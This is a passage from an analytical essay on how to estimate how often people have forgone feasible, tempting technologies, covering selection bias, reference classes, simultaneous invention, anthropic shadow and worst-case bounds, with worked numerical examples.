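These totals don't show how strongly anyone was tempted, because nobody stood to receive all the benefits. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* calls the uncertainty over who could have captured the value "the biggest reason for doubt" that the three cases show strong resistance to temptation. The temptation might have been closer to $10 billion or to $1 trillion. If the people who held back had little to gain, they may simply have followed their own interests.

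| Case | Value to society | Gain to particular actors |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year worldwide | About $10 billion a year for a large country; marginal for an oil company |
| Nuclear power replacing coal in the United States | $16 billion a year in cheaper electricity, $30 billion in avoided climate damage, 20,000 lives | Part of the $16 billion for each electricity company and its customers |
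| Challenge trials for Covid-19 vaccines | $0.8–1.8 trillion for the United States | Perhaps billions for a manufacturer; almost nothing for an ethics board |

The vaccine trials show how much smaller a temptation can be when measured by one manufacturer's gain. A hypothetical manufacturer with $40 billion a year in vaccine sales and a 40% profit margin, both within the ranges that AI Impacts gives, would make a profit of $16 billion a year. If approval two months earlier meant two more months of sales, it would gain about $2.7 billion, or 0.2% of the $1.3 trillion in the middle of the estimate for the United States.

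Even that figure may be too high. The United States government ordered hundreds of millions of doses in advance, and AI Impacts notes that demand was not changing fast. If the manufacturer sells the same number of doses either way, an earlier approval only brings its profit forward. At an interest rate of 10% a year, receiving $16 billion two months sooner is worth about $270 million. AI Impacts also suggests that a company that infected volunteers against the rules might not have survived the reaction. For a company worth $200 billion, a one in 750 chance of ruin would cancel out the $270 million.

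The manufacturer also needed permission from an ethics board, which would have gained almost nothing from a faster vaccine. A board can expect heavy criticism if volunteers die in a trial it approved, but little credit if the trial succeeds. The board's caution is therefore weak evidence that people can resist a large temptation, although it shows that a country can give the decision to people who are not tempted.

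Counting only profits would understate the temptation, because a government may also care about its citizens' health. The American government spent heavily to speed up the vaccines, and there was political pressure to approve one before the 2020 election. For a president or a health minister, the temptation may have been much closer to the vaccines' full value. A compiler should therefore name the actor before estimating the gain, and use the gain that actor expected at the time.

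### A test for candidate cases

Three kinds of evidence can help a compiler decide whether a technology was feasible and tempting:

| Evidence | Supports restraint | Supports a dead end or lack of demand |
|---|---|---|
| Documents from before the decision | Engineers expected the technology to work, and someone was still asking for money to build it | Trials had failed, or its supporters had lost interest |
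| Estimates by people with no stake in the decision | They thought it would work and would benefit the actor who gave it up | Only its promoters thought so |
| Later success elsewhere | Someone else made it work with methods available at the time, and gained from it | Others were free to try and failed, or succeeded only after a new invention |

Documents written before the outcome was known are valuable because hindsight could not have affected them. They can still mislead, since engineers who want funding may exaggerate what they can do, and an official who has already decided to cancel a project may commission a pessimistic report. Estimates from people with nothing to gain help to correct for this. The Italian government's estimate of the cost of giving up nuclear power does not qualify, because the government was campaigning to restore nuclear power.

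A technology's later success is the strongest evidence that it could have succeeded earlier when that success did not depend on new inventions. The modern electric car provides little evidence about electric cars in 1900 because it has a lithium-ion battery. Babbage's mechanical computer is better evidence because it probably needed no later invention.

There is strong evidence that nuclear power was feasible in Italy, as the country had already built nuclear plants before its voters rejected them, and neighbouring France now gets about 70% of its electricity from nuclear power. It is less certain how much Italy would have gained from nuclear power, but France at least found it worth using on a large scale.

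When everyone has given up a technology, a compiler can't check how it worked out for a country that adopted it. Nobody has deployed geoengineering, for example, so a compiler has to rely on documents and estimates. The more completely a technology has been forgone, the harder it is to show that it was feasible and wanted.

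## Choosing the set of technologies to count against

A compiler who could judge every unbuilt technology correctly would still have to decide which technologies to include in the denominator, because the set has no natural boundary. Sandberg observes that the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts. If a designer can choose among ten kinds of part, there are 10^n ways to fill n positions, before counting the ways to connect the parts. For a machine with 20 parts, that is 10^20 designs. A workshop that had built one every second since the universe began would have finished less than half a percent of them.

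Almost none of the unbuilt designs are cases of restraint. Requiring a technology to be feasible and tempting excludes nearly all of these designs, but someone has to decide how large a gain counts as tempting. Suppose 10,000 technologies each had an expected gain of at least $1 million, and people gave up 300 of them. If 200 of the 10,000 had an expected gain of at least $1 billion, and people gave up 20 of those, R is 3% with the lower threshold and 10% with the higher one. The higher threshold would instead give the lower rate if people find large gains harder to refuse.

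### The reference class problem

The same difficulty affects probabilities in general. A fifty-year-old woman who wants to know her chance of living to eighty may be a smoker, a marathon runner and a resident of Glasgow, and each of those groups has its own survival rate. Philosophers call this the reference class problem and have usually treated it as a difficulty for frequentists, who define a probability as the frequency of an outcome within a class. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it also affects the rival theories, or at least the versions that give people any guidance.

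Hájek separates a metaphysical problem from an epistemological one. The metaphysical problem is which class determines the true probability of an event. He thinks it disappears once people accept that probabilities are conditional. The woman has one chance of reaching eighty given that she smokes and another given that she runs, but she has no chance that is independent of any class. Hájek concedes that the epistemological problem remains, which is deciding which of these probabilities she should rely on when she buys a pension.

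A historian who only wants to describe the past can avoid the difficulty of choosing a class by naming the class each rate describes. People can have given up 10% of one group of weapons and 2% of one group of medicines. But a new technology belongs to many classes, so a forecaster has to decide which class's rate is the right one to start from.

Hans Reichenbach, a leading frequentist, advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. A narrow class of technologies may contain too few cases for a precise estimate. If people gave up 20 of 200 technologies in a broad class, the rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 15%. If they gave up 1 of 5 in a narrow class, the rate is 20%, but the interval runs from under 1% to about 72%.

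There may also be no single narrowest class. Suppose people have abandoned 40% of proposals to release modified organisms outdoors, but only 5% of new methods of disease control. A gene drive, which spreads an altered gene through a wild population, belongs to both classes if it is meant to stop mosquitoes from carrying malaria. Without records of earlier cases in both classes, the statistics can't show which rate to use.

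The problem is less serious for someone who makes many predictions at once. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can then reduce it efficiently, although they cannot solve it for an individual case. An insurer can manage with imperfect classes because it can check its predictions against thousands of customers, but a government worried about one unprecedented technology has no such check.

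A class is more useful if its members share features that affect whether restraint succeeds. Sandberg suggests, from his survey of bans, that they can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when there is a single point of decision and enforcement. A forecaster could use these features to choose comparable cases. But they fit Sandberg's examples partly because he drew them from those examples, so they would need testing on bans he did not survey.

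### Choosing cases by their outcome

The existing lists of forgone technologies contain only cases in which somebody held back. Political scientists call this selecting on the dependent variable, which means choosing cases because they had the outcome under study. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes (1990) re-tested well-known arguments on cases chosen in other ways and showed what can go wrong with this kind of selection.

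Her main example is economic growth. Scholars trying to explain why some poor countries had grown so fast usually studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five had kept their trade unions weak or under control while growing fastest, so many of the scholars concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow. They had not checked whether slow-growing countries repressed labour too.

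Geddes did check, using American government reports on human rights to score labour repression in developing countries from 1 (unions organised and went on strike freely) to 4 (the government banned or completely controlled unions, or violence against workers was very severe). She compared the scores with growth in income per person from 1960 to 1982. Differences in repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth in East Asia, but for 7% across the developing world, where the relationship was slightly negative and slow-growing countries repressed labour as often as fast-growing ones.

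The East Asian result shows that compilers can select for an outcome without meaning to, even when they include every case in a group. Studying every country in East Asia amounted to choosing fast growth, because the region grew by 5.2% a year on average while Latin America grew by 2.2% and Africa by 1.0%. Including every technology that diplomats had discussed at arms control conferences would create a similar bias, because diplomats tend to discuss technologies that somebody already wants to restrict.

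Geddes showed that the five famous cases could not by themselves support the theory about labour. She did not claim to have disproved it. Her scores were rough, and a relationship might appear once a researcher allowed for other differences between countries.

The same applies to any theory of why people give up technologies. Suppose a list has 20 forgone technologies, and the public was alarmed about 15 of them. This alone doesn't show that public alarm leads to restraint. The table adds 180 technologies that people built, with two hypothetical counts of how many of those caused alarm.

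| | Public alarm | No public alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Forgone | 15 | 5 |
| Built, first possibility | 135 | 45 |
| R, first possibility | 10% | 10% |
| Built, second possibility | 15 | 165 |
| R, second possibility | 50% | 2.9% |

In the first possibility, alarm makes no difference to how often technologies are forgone. In the second, technologies that caused alarm are forgone 17 times as often as those that did not. The list of forgone technologies is the same in both. Restricting the list to one kind of technology would not help, because the compiler would still know nothing about the ones people built. Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, likewise argue that researchers should worry about selection bias even if they do not want to generalise beyond their cases.

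Geddes also tested Theda Skocpol's claim that military threats from abroad help to start revolutions. Skocpol had studied the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions and a few contrasting cases, but none that would test this claim. Geddes took nine Latin American countries that had the village structure and independent upper class that Skocpol's theory also requires. She looked for wars that one of these countries lost and in which it was invaded or lost territory. Seven such defeats led to no revolution within 20 years. Bolivia had a revolution in 1952 after a defeat in 1935, while Mexico and Nicaragua had revolutions without any recent defeat. She calls this evidence imperfect because she did not choose the countries at random.

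A similar test for technologies would start from a supposed cause of restraint, such as a warning from prominent scientists, and collect every technology for which that cause was present. Sandberg's survey is closer to this design than the lists by Maas and AI Impacts, because it includes bans that failed as well as bans that held. In the 1990s, for example, the American government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption through export controls, but people could easily copy the code and send it over the internet. Drug production and use are likewise still widespread after decades of prohibition. But Sandberg's cases are mostly attempts at control, so they can't show how often people gave up a technology without a ban, or how often nobody tried to stop one.

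The choice of a study's end date can also select the outcome. Albert Hirschman argued that competing groups in Chile would eventually learn to stop pushing up prices. His data ended in 1961, when inflation was 10%, down from 84% in 1955. Geddes extended the series to 1972 and found no sign that the groups had learned. A historian who writes about a ban because it seems to be working has also chosen a favourable end date.

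Even a random sample can be biased if some cases disappeared before it was drawn. Geddes imagines a sixteenth-century military innovation so useful that states without it were conquered. Someone sampling eighteenth-century states would find that all of them had it, and could not tell that it had mattered to their survival. The sample would also make restraint look impossible, because any state that had refused the innovation would have disappeared. Samples of surviving states may therefore underestimate how often states refused decisive weapons, although the missing cases would also show that refusing them had been disastrous.

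Geddes still saw a use for studies that select on the outcome. They show in detail how something happened and suggest causes that other researchers can test. The lists of forgone technologies can serve the same purpose.

### The possibility principle

A compiler who wants to add technologies that people built has far too many to choose from. Researchers who study revolutions have the same problem with countries that had none. Canada had no revolution in 1890, but Skocpol did not analyse it, and few readers would think she should have. In *The Possibility Principle*, Mahoney and Goertz (2004) recommend including a "negative" case, in which the outcome of interest did not occur, only if that outcome was possible.

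They apply it through two rules. Under the rule of inclusion, a case is relevant if at least one factor in the researcher's theory made the outcome more likely. Under the rule of exclusion, which takes precedence, a case is irrelevant if any one factor was enough to rule out the outcome. A country with a rebellious peasantry would be relevant to a study of revolution under the first rule, but would be excluded if it also had a feature the researcher believed made revolution impossible.

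A technology is relevant to a base rate of restraint only if somebody could have built it and somebody could have held it back. This is why F excludes machines that would never have worked. The invention of Scotch tape in 1930 is poor evidence that people can't restrain themselves, because nobody had any reason to give it up.

| Technology | Reason to build it | Reason to hold back | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
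| Strong encryption | Private communication and trade | Crime and national security | Count as built |
| Radiological weapons | Denying territory to an enemy | Political embarrassment and competing weapons | Count as forgone, if the definition allows testing |
| Scotch tape | Large market | None that anyone noticed | Leave out |
| Machine for spreading caviar on roads | None | Waste | Leave out |
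| Perpetual-motion machine | Free energy | None needed | Leave out, as impossible |

Leaving out technologies that worried nobody can change the rate a great deal. Suppose people built 1,000 tempting technologies and gave up 50, so that R is 4.8%. If all 50 of the forgone technologies had worried someone, but only 200 of the built ones had, the rate among technologies that worried someone is 50 out of 250, or 20%. The 20% rate is more useful to someone asking about a technology that many people fear, because the 4.8% rate covers all tempting technologies, most of which nobody wanted to stop.

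The principle depends on a theory of what makes restraint possible, but a compiler usually wants the list in order to develop such a theory. A compiler who believes that only governments can stop a technology will leave out inventions that no government considered banning, and so cannot discover from the list that professional norms sometimes stop them. Compilers can reduce this problem by making the list under several theories and reporting how much the rate changes.

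The inclusion rule can also let in almost every technology. Suppose a compiler lists five factors that favour restraint and includes any technology with at least one of them. If each factor is present in 20% of technologies, independently of the others, then 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%, of technologies qualify. With ten factors, 89% do.

Possibility is also a matter of degree. *Negative Case Selection* says the method suits theories built on yes-or-no variables better than probabilistic ones. A technology with a one in a thousand chance of being stopped is strictly possible to stop, so the compiler has to choose the minimum chance a technology needs to be counted. A higher minimum will usually raise R by excluding technologies that people were almost certain to build. Gisselquist writes in *Paired Comparison and Theory Development* that political scientists often complain that guidelines for choosing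 cases are impossibly hard to follow, and that many admit they chose their own cases largely for practical reasons.

### What counts as one technology

After deciding which technologies are relevant, a compiler still has to decide what counts as a separate technology. The magazine Asterisk describes a project that did this for inventions, a "historical tech tree" with more than 1,550 technologies, from stone tools to robotaxis. Its compiler generally gives a technology its own entry if it has a Wikipedia page and provides a new capability. New car models after 1885 do not qualify, but the hybrid electric car of 1900 does. When several people invented the same thing independently, the tree usually shows only the earliest version.

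The tree would be a convenient choice for B, but some of Maas's entries are much narrower than a typical entry in the tree. Teller's ten-gigaton bomb is one design for a nuclear weapon, and governments have built dozens of other designs that the tree's rules might combine into one or two entries. With the tree as B and Maas's 160 candidates as F, R would be 160 out of 1,710, or 9.4%. If each entry in the tree covered ten designs comparable to Maas's cases, B would be 15,500 and R would fall to 1%. The tree also includes inventions that nobody had a reason to give up, and omits inventions too obscure for Wikipedia.

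Nuclear weapons show how much the counting unit can matter even when everyone agrees on the facts. As a single technology they belong in B, because the United States built them in 1945. Maas instead counts 31 to 38 national programmes that states undertook or considered. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, so if each accounts for one programme, 22 to 29 programmes have not left a state with nuclear weapons. One could also count all 193 members of the United Nations, of which 184 have no nuclear weapons of their own.

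| Counting unit | Without the weapon | Total | Rate | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The technology | 0 | 1 | 0% | Did humanity as a whole forgo nuclear weapons? |
| National programmes | 22–29 | 31–38 | 71–76% | How often does a state that considers or starts a programme end up without the bomb? |
| All states | 184 | 193 | 95% | How likely is a randomly chosen state to have no bomb? |

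Only the programme rate approximates R for states. It treats every unfinished programme as abandoned, and it counts South Africa as having forgone the bomb, although the country built several and later dismantled them. Moving South Africa to B lowers the range to 68–74%. Some of the other states may also have considered a bomb without being able to make one. The rate for all states does not measure restraint, because more than 150 of them apparently never had a programme, and many of those lacked the means or a reason to start one.

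The first two rates are compatible because one successful programme is enough to bring the technology into existence. The programme rate should therefore be little comfort to someone who fears that a technology will exist at all. It is more relevant to the question of how far a dangerous technology will spread once a few states have it.

The programmes also affected one another. Sandberg says that restricting raw materials, processes and key components proved feasible even though the general principles of the bomb did not stay secret. He adds that the effort to stop its spread has relied more on political pressure than on law. Some states therefore gave up their programmes under pressure from others that already had the weapon. These cases are better evidence of what powerful states can impose on weaker ones than of what powerful states would give up themselves.

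### Simultaneous invention

People who think that technology follows a fixed course often point out that many inventions have more than one inventor. For example, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed for a patent on the telephone on 14 February 1876. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of Wired, collects much of the evidence in *Progression of the Inevitable* (2009). He describes how the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for parallel discoveries between 1420 and 1901. The psychologist Dean Simonton later combined their list with several others into a set of 1,546 cases.

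The sociologist Robert Merton argued that such lists are too short because scientists often abandon a line of work when they learn that somebody else has begun it. Many discoveries credited to one person would otherwise soon have been made by someone else too. Surveys support him. When Warren Hagstrom asked 1,718 American scientists in 1974 whether others had ever anticipated their research, 46% said this had happened once or twice and 16% three times or more.

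Mechanize relies on the same pattern in its essay on the future of AI, which Luke Drago quotes at length in *Technocalvinism*. Mechanize writes that technologies "emerge almost spontaneously when the necessary conditions are in place". One of its examples is GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022. Mechanize estimates that enough computing power had become available about two years earlier.

Lists of simultaneous inventions do not show how many feasible technologies nobody ever made, which is the evidence most needed to estimate a base rate. The lists contain only things that people invented at least twice, so a technology that nobody made could not appear on them. Merton's argument reclassifies some inventions with one inventor as having two, but it does not add any technologies that nobody invented.

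Simonton's own statistics even suggest that the group with none could be large. He found that the numbers of inventions with two, three or more inventors followed a Poisson distribution, a pattern that arises when many people each have a small chance of success. If each feasible invention has λ independent inventors on average, the share with exactly k inventors is

P(k) = λ^k e^(−λ) / k!

The ratio of inventions with three inventors to those with two is then λ/3. Suppose a list has 300 inventions with two inventors and 100 with three. The ratio is one third, so λ is 1, and the formula implies 600 inventions with one inventor and 600 that nobody made. Real inventions are not equally easy to find, so the figure of 600 missed inventions is not a serious estimate, but the example shows that frequent simultaneous invention is consistent with many missed opportunities.

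On this model, people missed these inventions by chance and might still make them later, so the misses would not be cases of restraint. The model also can't detect restraint, because a technology that everyone avoided as dangerous would have its own λ close to zero, whatever the average for the technologies on the list.

Simultaneous invention is good evidence for the narrower claim that one inventor's refusal rarely prevents an invention. If an average of three people would independently invent something, the chance that nobody does is e^(−3), or 5%. If each of them has a 50% chance of refusing, that rises to e^(−1.5), or 22%, and with a 90% chance of refusing it is 74%. Potential inventors can therefore stop a technology if most of them refuse, even when one of them refusing alone could not. We can't tell from the historical lists how common such shared refusals have been.

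The lists also don't specify what counts as one technology. Kelly reports that 23 people invented incandescent bulbs before Edison, and concludes that the electric light was inevitable but Edison's particular bulb was not. During the Second World War, six teams in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States independently worked out the same formula for a nuclear chain reaction. Only two of them used it in experiments, and one of those two built a bomb. Six teams therefore arrived at the technology if it is defined as the formula, but only one if it is defined as the bomb.

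### Convergence between isolated societies

The strongest version of the argument compares societies that had no contact. Inventors in Europe and America read the same journals, so they may have made the same inventions only because they shared ideas. Mechanize points out that when Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been separate for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigated farms, street grids, dyed cotton clothing, money, tax officials and professional armies. This is as close as history comes to repeating an experiment, and Mechanize infers that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.

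Kelly adds examples from prehistory. People in the Americas and in Southeast Asia independently invented the blowgun, with similar padded darts and poisons and the same unusual way of holding it. Farming began independently in about six places. The archaeologist John Troeng catalogued 53 innovations that arose separately in Africa, western Eurasia, and East Asia or Australia. Kelly compared the order in which they appeared in the three regions and found a correlation of 0.93.

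This is independent evidence that many inventions were not lucky accidents. But Troeng included only innovations that had appeared in all three regions, so the correlation concerns their order and can't show how often a region missed one. The Americas offer a better test, because innovations didn't have to appear there to be included. Of the 53 innovations, 22 (42%) also appeared in the Americas. The true figure could be higher, since archaeologists may not have found some of the others yet and people reached the Americas later than the other regions. Still, the list should favor convergence, because every innovation on it had arisen three times.

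Drago, who co-founded the AI company Workshop Labs, replies to Mechanize with examples of technologies that some societies did without. People in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport, although the Maya built a raised road more than sixty miles long. Some historians attribute this to a lack of suitable draught animals. Drago answers that people could have pushed carts or wheelbarrows themselves, and that the Incas had llamas, which they loaded with packs. The llamas are a weak example because they lived in the Andes, where Inca roads often had steps, but the wheelbarrow is a better one. Drago also mentions Roman concrete, which later builders could not reproduce for nearly two thousand years, and the many regions where people lived without a state.

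How similar the two societies look also depends on how broadly one describes them. Spain had ships that could cross an ocean, and the Aztecs did not. Chinese printers used movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but they needed thousands of characters while European printers needed a few dozen letters, and movable type spread much faster in Europe. Someone who counts printing as one technology sees convergence, while someone more interested in its effects on society sees two quite different histories and may suspect that small local differences accumulate instead of cancelling out.

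Drago's examples count against the claim that every society develops the same technologies in the same order. They add little to F, because nobody has found evidence that Mesoamerican rulers or craftsmen decided against using wheeled vehicles on their roads.

Mechanize could still defend a narrower claim. It accepts that people can hold back technologies with good substitutes, such as nuclear energy, which coal, oil and gas can replace, but says the real test is a technology that gives a unique and overwhelming advantage. Its main example is nuclear weapons. Drago objects that this makes the theory unfalsifiable, because a defender can say that any technology people failed to develop must not have offered such an advantage.

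The objection is fair as long as people judge a technology's advantage after the outcome is known. Mechanize's claim would be testable if somebody listed the technologies that promised a decisive advantage before knowing which ones people would build, and later counted how many were built. Past forecasts can supply such lists.

One such prediction was that human cloning was inevitable. Dave Karpf, a media scholar who has studied Wired's back issues, reports that the magazine made it repeatedly between 1997 and 2002. In 1998 the physicist Richard Seed wrote in Wired that if he did not clone a human, someone else would. A cover story in February 2001 predicted that somebody would clone a human within twelve months. Karpf found that human cloning was still science fiction in 2024. He argues that the forecasters imagined a lone genius breaking the rules, whereas the work would have needed a laboratory,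 years of funding and a whole team willing to deceive its university and risk its careers.

Mechanize could reply that cloning offered nobody a decisive advantage, and the apparent lack of demand would support that. But Seed's failed prediction still shows that a list of simultaneous inventions leaves out technologies that were predicted but never developed. If he had been right, cloning might have joined the list as soon as a second laboratory succeeded.

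## How the errors combine and which way they push

Unrecorded decisions make restraint look rarer than it was, and false cases make it look more common. To work out the combined effect, suppose a compiler finds a share d_F of the forgone technologies and a share d_B of the built ones, and also lists X false cases. The two shares are the record probabilities for each kind of technology. The compiler will then get roughly

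observed rate = (d_F·F + X) / (d_F·F + X + d_B·B)

If there are no false cases (X = 0), the ratio of forgone to built technologies on the list is F/B multiplied by d_F/d_B, so only the ratio of the two record probabilities matters, as with the chances of remembering a case. Finding fewer genuine cases doesn't reduce the number of false ones, however. Fifteen false cases have little effect on a list with hundreds of genuine entries, but they can make up most of a short one.

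In the table, people gave up 20 tempting technologies and built 180, so the true rate is 10%. All the inputs are invented.

| Compiler's errors | Forgone technologies found | False cases | Built technologies found | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 | 180 | 10% |
| d_F = 0.25, d_B = 0.9 | 5 | 0 | 162 | 3% |
| The same, plus 15 false cases | 5 | 15 | 162 | 11% |
| The same, with d_B cut to 0.2 | 5 | 15 | 36 | 36% |

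The 11% in the third row is nearly right only because two errors offset each other. Three quarters of the entries under restraint are false, and three quarters of the real cases are missing. Correcting only one of these errors would make the estimate worse. Removing the false cases would lower the rate to 3%, while finding 90% of the forgone technologies but keeping the false cases would raise it to 17%. A plausible rate is therefore poor evidence that the list behind it is sound.

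The last row describes a compiler who makes little effort to find technologies that people built. The lists by Maas and AI Impacts are the extreme case. Their d_B is zero, so the formula gives 100% whatever F is.

One cause can also affect several inputs. Secrecy lowered d_F by hiding Britain's decision against radiological weapons, but it also added to X by hiding the Soviet biological weapons programme. A compiler therefore can't tell whether the observed rate is too high or too low just from knowing that governments worked on a kind of weapon in secret.

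### Whether people underestimate restraint

In his Verfassungsblog essay, Maas argues that people probably underestimate how often actors have held back. He points to missing records, hindsight, and technologies so absent today that nobody realises they were ever an option. All three lower d_F but not d_B, because a technology that people built usually leaves products, users and documents.

The lists may lead to overestimates because they collect successes, and some of their entries may be false. AI Impacts includes cases in which someone "seemingly had a large incentive" to pursue a technology, so a case can be listed before anyone has confirmed that the incentive was real. Loose definitions can also inflate the count. Only four of the twelve cases compared earlier are technologies that nobody has ever built, so the other eight don't count if the question is how often a technology never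 comes into existence.

The two arguments can be compared directly, because the observed rate is too low when

X < F(d_B − d_F)

and too high when X is larger than that. The right-hand side is the number of forgone technologies that the compiler missed but would have found if they were as easy to find as built ones. In the second and third rows of the table it is 20 × 0.65, or 13, so the 15 false cases slightly more than make up for the missing ones.

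Maas therefore has to assume that forgone technologies are harder to find than built ones, and that false cases do not offset the forgone technologies that are missed. Someone who thinks restraint is overestimated can accept the first assumption and reject the second. If built technologies are instead harder to find than forgone ones (d_B < d_F), the estimated rate is too high even without any false cases.

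Both sides may be right about different readers, since general histories rarely cover unbuilt machines and a list like Maas's is almost entirely about them.

### Observer selection

Maas compares the neglect of unbuilt technologies with the "anthropic shadow", an argument about estimating the risk of human extinction. People can't find a catastrophe in their past that killed everyone, because nobody would have survived to find it. If building some technology might have killed everyone, survivors looking back will overestimate how common restraint was.

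Suppose 1,000 civilisations each have an even chance of forgoing a dangerous technology, and building it has a 20% chance of being fatal. About 500 hold back and 500 build, and 100 of the builders die out. Of the 900 survivors, 500, or 56%, held back. The effect is tiny for less dangerous technologies. If the true rate of restraint is 10% and building is fatal 1% of the time, the rate among survivors will be 10.1%.

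Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, give a general formula. If an event has probability P and humanity would survive it with probability Q, the chance that survivors find the event in their past is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

The paper gives the example of a volcanic eruption that has a 50% chance of occurring in a million years and that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving. Survivors have only a one in 11 chance of finding an eruption in their past, so the true probability is 5.5 times what they would estimate from their history. This factor grows as the event becomes less survivable, and the paper concludes that historical estimates deserve no confidence at all for an event that nobody could survive.

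Ćirković and colleagues apply this to one technology, the particle collider. Hut and Rees had argued in 1983 that colliders were safe because cosmic rays had struck the Earth and the Moon at much higher energies for about 4.5 billion years without destroying them. Ćirković and colleagues replied that this record gives no reassurance, because no observer could have found a different one. Their paper is mostly about natural hazards such as asteroids, and they accept that people can generally learn little about the dangers they create from statistics of the distant past.

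In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) argues that survivors should not correct their estimates. He imagines a man who flips a coin many times to find out how often it lands heads, while his dog watches. The dog may bark each time it sees heads, but this time it never does. Its silence is evidence that there were few heads, but the man has already counted them, so he learns nothing more about the coin from the silence. Survival is likewise evidence that few dangerous events occurred, but it adds nothing for someone who already knows how many there were.

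The same reasoning applies to technologies. Suppose a civilisation has faced nine decisions like the one above, and its records show that it held back five times and built four times. If the chance of restraint is R each time, the probability of surviving with this record is

126 × R^5 × (1 − R)^4 × 0.8^4

The last factor, the chance of surviving four builds, does not depend on R, so it does not affect which value of R fits best. That value is 5/9, or 56%, and the survivors have no reason to lower it to 50%.

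This is compatible with the example of the 1,000 civilisations. If survivors know that R is 50%, they should expect to find restraint in about 56% of their past decisions. If they don't know R, they must also consider that civilisations with a higher R are more likely to survive. Thomas shows that this second consideration cancels the correction, and he calls its omission from the earlier work a form of base-rate neglect.

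He accepts that part of his argument is disputable, because it depends on how people should reason about chances that affect how many observers exist. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post that also rejects the correction, carries the label "extremely uncertain". The dispute makes little difference for most technologies, because few could have killed everyone.

Thomas's argument does not remove ordinary survivorship bias. He gives the example of a researcher who seeks out ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet. Their long lives provide little evidence about the diet, because the researcher would have found such people even if the diet were unhealthy. Samples of surviving states, such as the one Geddes imagined, have the same problem.

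### The direction of each error

The table lists the errors from this and earlier sections. Some distort F or B themselves, and others affect the chance that a compiler finds a case.

| Error | Effect on the count | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that left no record | Lowers d_F | Too low |
| Better memory for weapons and failed treaties | Raises d_B relative to d_F | Too low |
| Feasible technologies dismissed in hindsight | Lowers d_F | Too low |
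| Definition stricter than the question requires | Lowers d_F | Too low |
| Restraints that ended before the count | Lowers d_F | Too low |
| Only the most determined builders included | Lowers d_F | Too low |
| States that refused a weapon and disappeared | Lowers d_F | Too low |
| Built technologies that nobody had reason to stop | Inflates B | Too low |
| Better memory for famous successes | Raises d_F relative to d_B | Too high |
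| Legendary bans and secret programmes | Adds to X | Too high |
| Infeasible or unwanted technologies | Adds to X | Too high |
| Definition looser than the question requires | Acts like X | Too high |
| Temporary restraints counted as permanent | Acts like X | Too high |
| Cases chosen because somebody held back | Lowers d_B, sometimes to zero | Too high |
| Narrow units for forgone technologies, broad ones for built | Inflates F relative to B | Too high |
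| Observer selection | Lowers d_B | Too high, or unaffected if Thomas is right |

The errors differ so much in size that counting how many push each way does not show their overall effect. Leaving out every technology people built makes the forgone rate 100%, and no error in the other direction can offset that. In a list that includes built technologies, missing records could easily be the largest error. A compiler therefore has to judge the direction of the overall error separately for each list, based on the method used to compile it.

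### Worst-case bounds

A compiler who can't estimate the errors can still work out which rates the evidence rules out. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, describes a method he first proposed in 1989 for data with missing outcomes. The researcher calculates the rate twice, first as if every missing case had the outcome of interest and then as if none had. The true rate must lie between the two results, which differ by the share of cases that are missing.

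Suppose a compiler knows that there were 200 tempting technologies and has correctly recorded 5 as forgone and 162 as built. The other 33 are missing. If people built all 33, the rate of forgoing is 5 out of 200, or 2.5%. If people gave up all 33, it is 38 out of 200, or 19%. If the compiler had found only 36 of the built technologies, 159 cases would be missing, and the rate could be anywhere from 2.5% to 82%.

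Real bounds would be wider, because nobody knows the total. If 1,000 technologies were missing instead of 33, the bounds around the first compiler's 167 cases would run from 0.4% to 86%. With no limit on the number missing, they approach 0% and 100%. The bounds also assume that the recorded outcomes are correct, so allowing for false cases would widen them further.

A longer list compiled in the same way would not help, because it would also miss more cases. Francesca Molinari explains in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) that this kind of problem shrinks only if researchers collect better data, such as data with fewer missing outcomes.

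Some statisticians have found such bounds too wide to be useful. According to the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), Cochran used the idea for surveys in 1953 but abandoned it because the results were often very conservative. Manski thinks researchers should accept wide bounds when the evidence supports nothing narrower. He warns of the "lure of incredible certitude", the temptation to get a precise answer by making assumptions that nobody can defend.

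Stronger assumptions can narrow the bounds, but they make the result less credible, which Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. A compiler who assumed that people gave up the missing technologies as often as the recorded ones would get a single figure, 3% for the list of 5 and 162, but that assumption is hard to defend because dropped ideas leave so few records.

A weaker assumption is that forgone technologies are at least as hard to find as built ones, but at most ten times as hard. If the list has no false cases, the true rate then lies between 3% and 24%. The limit of ten is a guess, but readers can recalculate the range with a different limit.

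Researchers can also combine bounds from several groups if they assume that the true rate is the same in each. In one of Manski's examples, the records of three clinicians put their patients' chance of survival at 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%. If the chance is the same for all three groups, it must be between 50% and 60%. A compiler could combine bounds for military and medical technologies only by assuming that people forgo weapons as often as medicines, which is doubtful.

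Reporting only the bounds can also hide useful information. Guido Imbens points out in *Instrumental Variables* (2014) that two datasets can give the same bounds even when only one contains clear evidence about part of the population. He suggests reporting both the bounds and the result for that part. For technologies, one such part is national nuclear weapons programmes, whose outcomes historians know far better than those of technologies in general.

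### What an uncertain base rate does to a forecast

A forecaster can start from a base rate and then adjust it for evidence about the case in question. The usual method is Bayes' rule, which is simplest with odds. A rate of 10%, for example, is odds of 10 to 90. The rule is

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if restraint succeeds / chance of the evidence if restraint fails)

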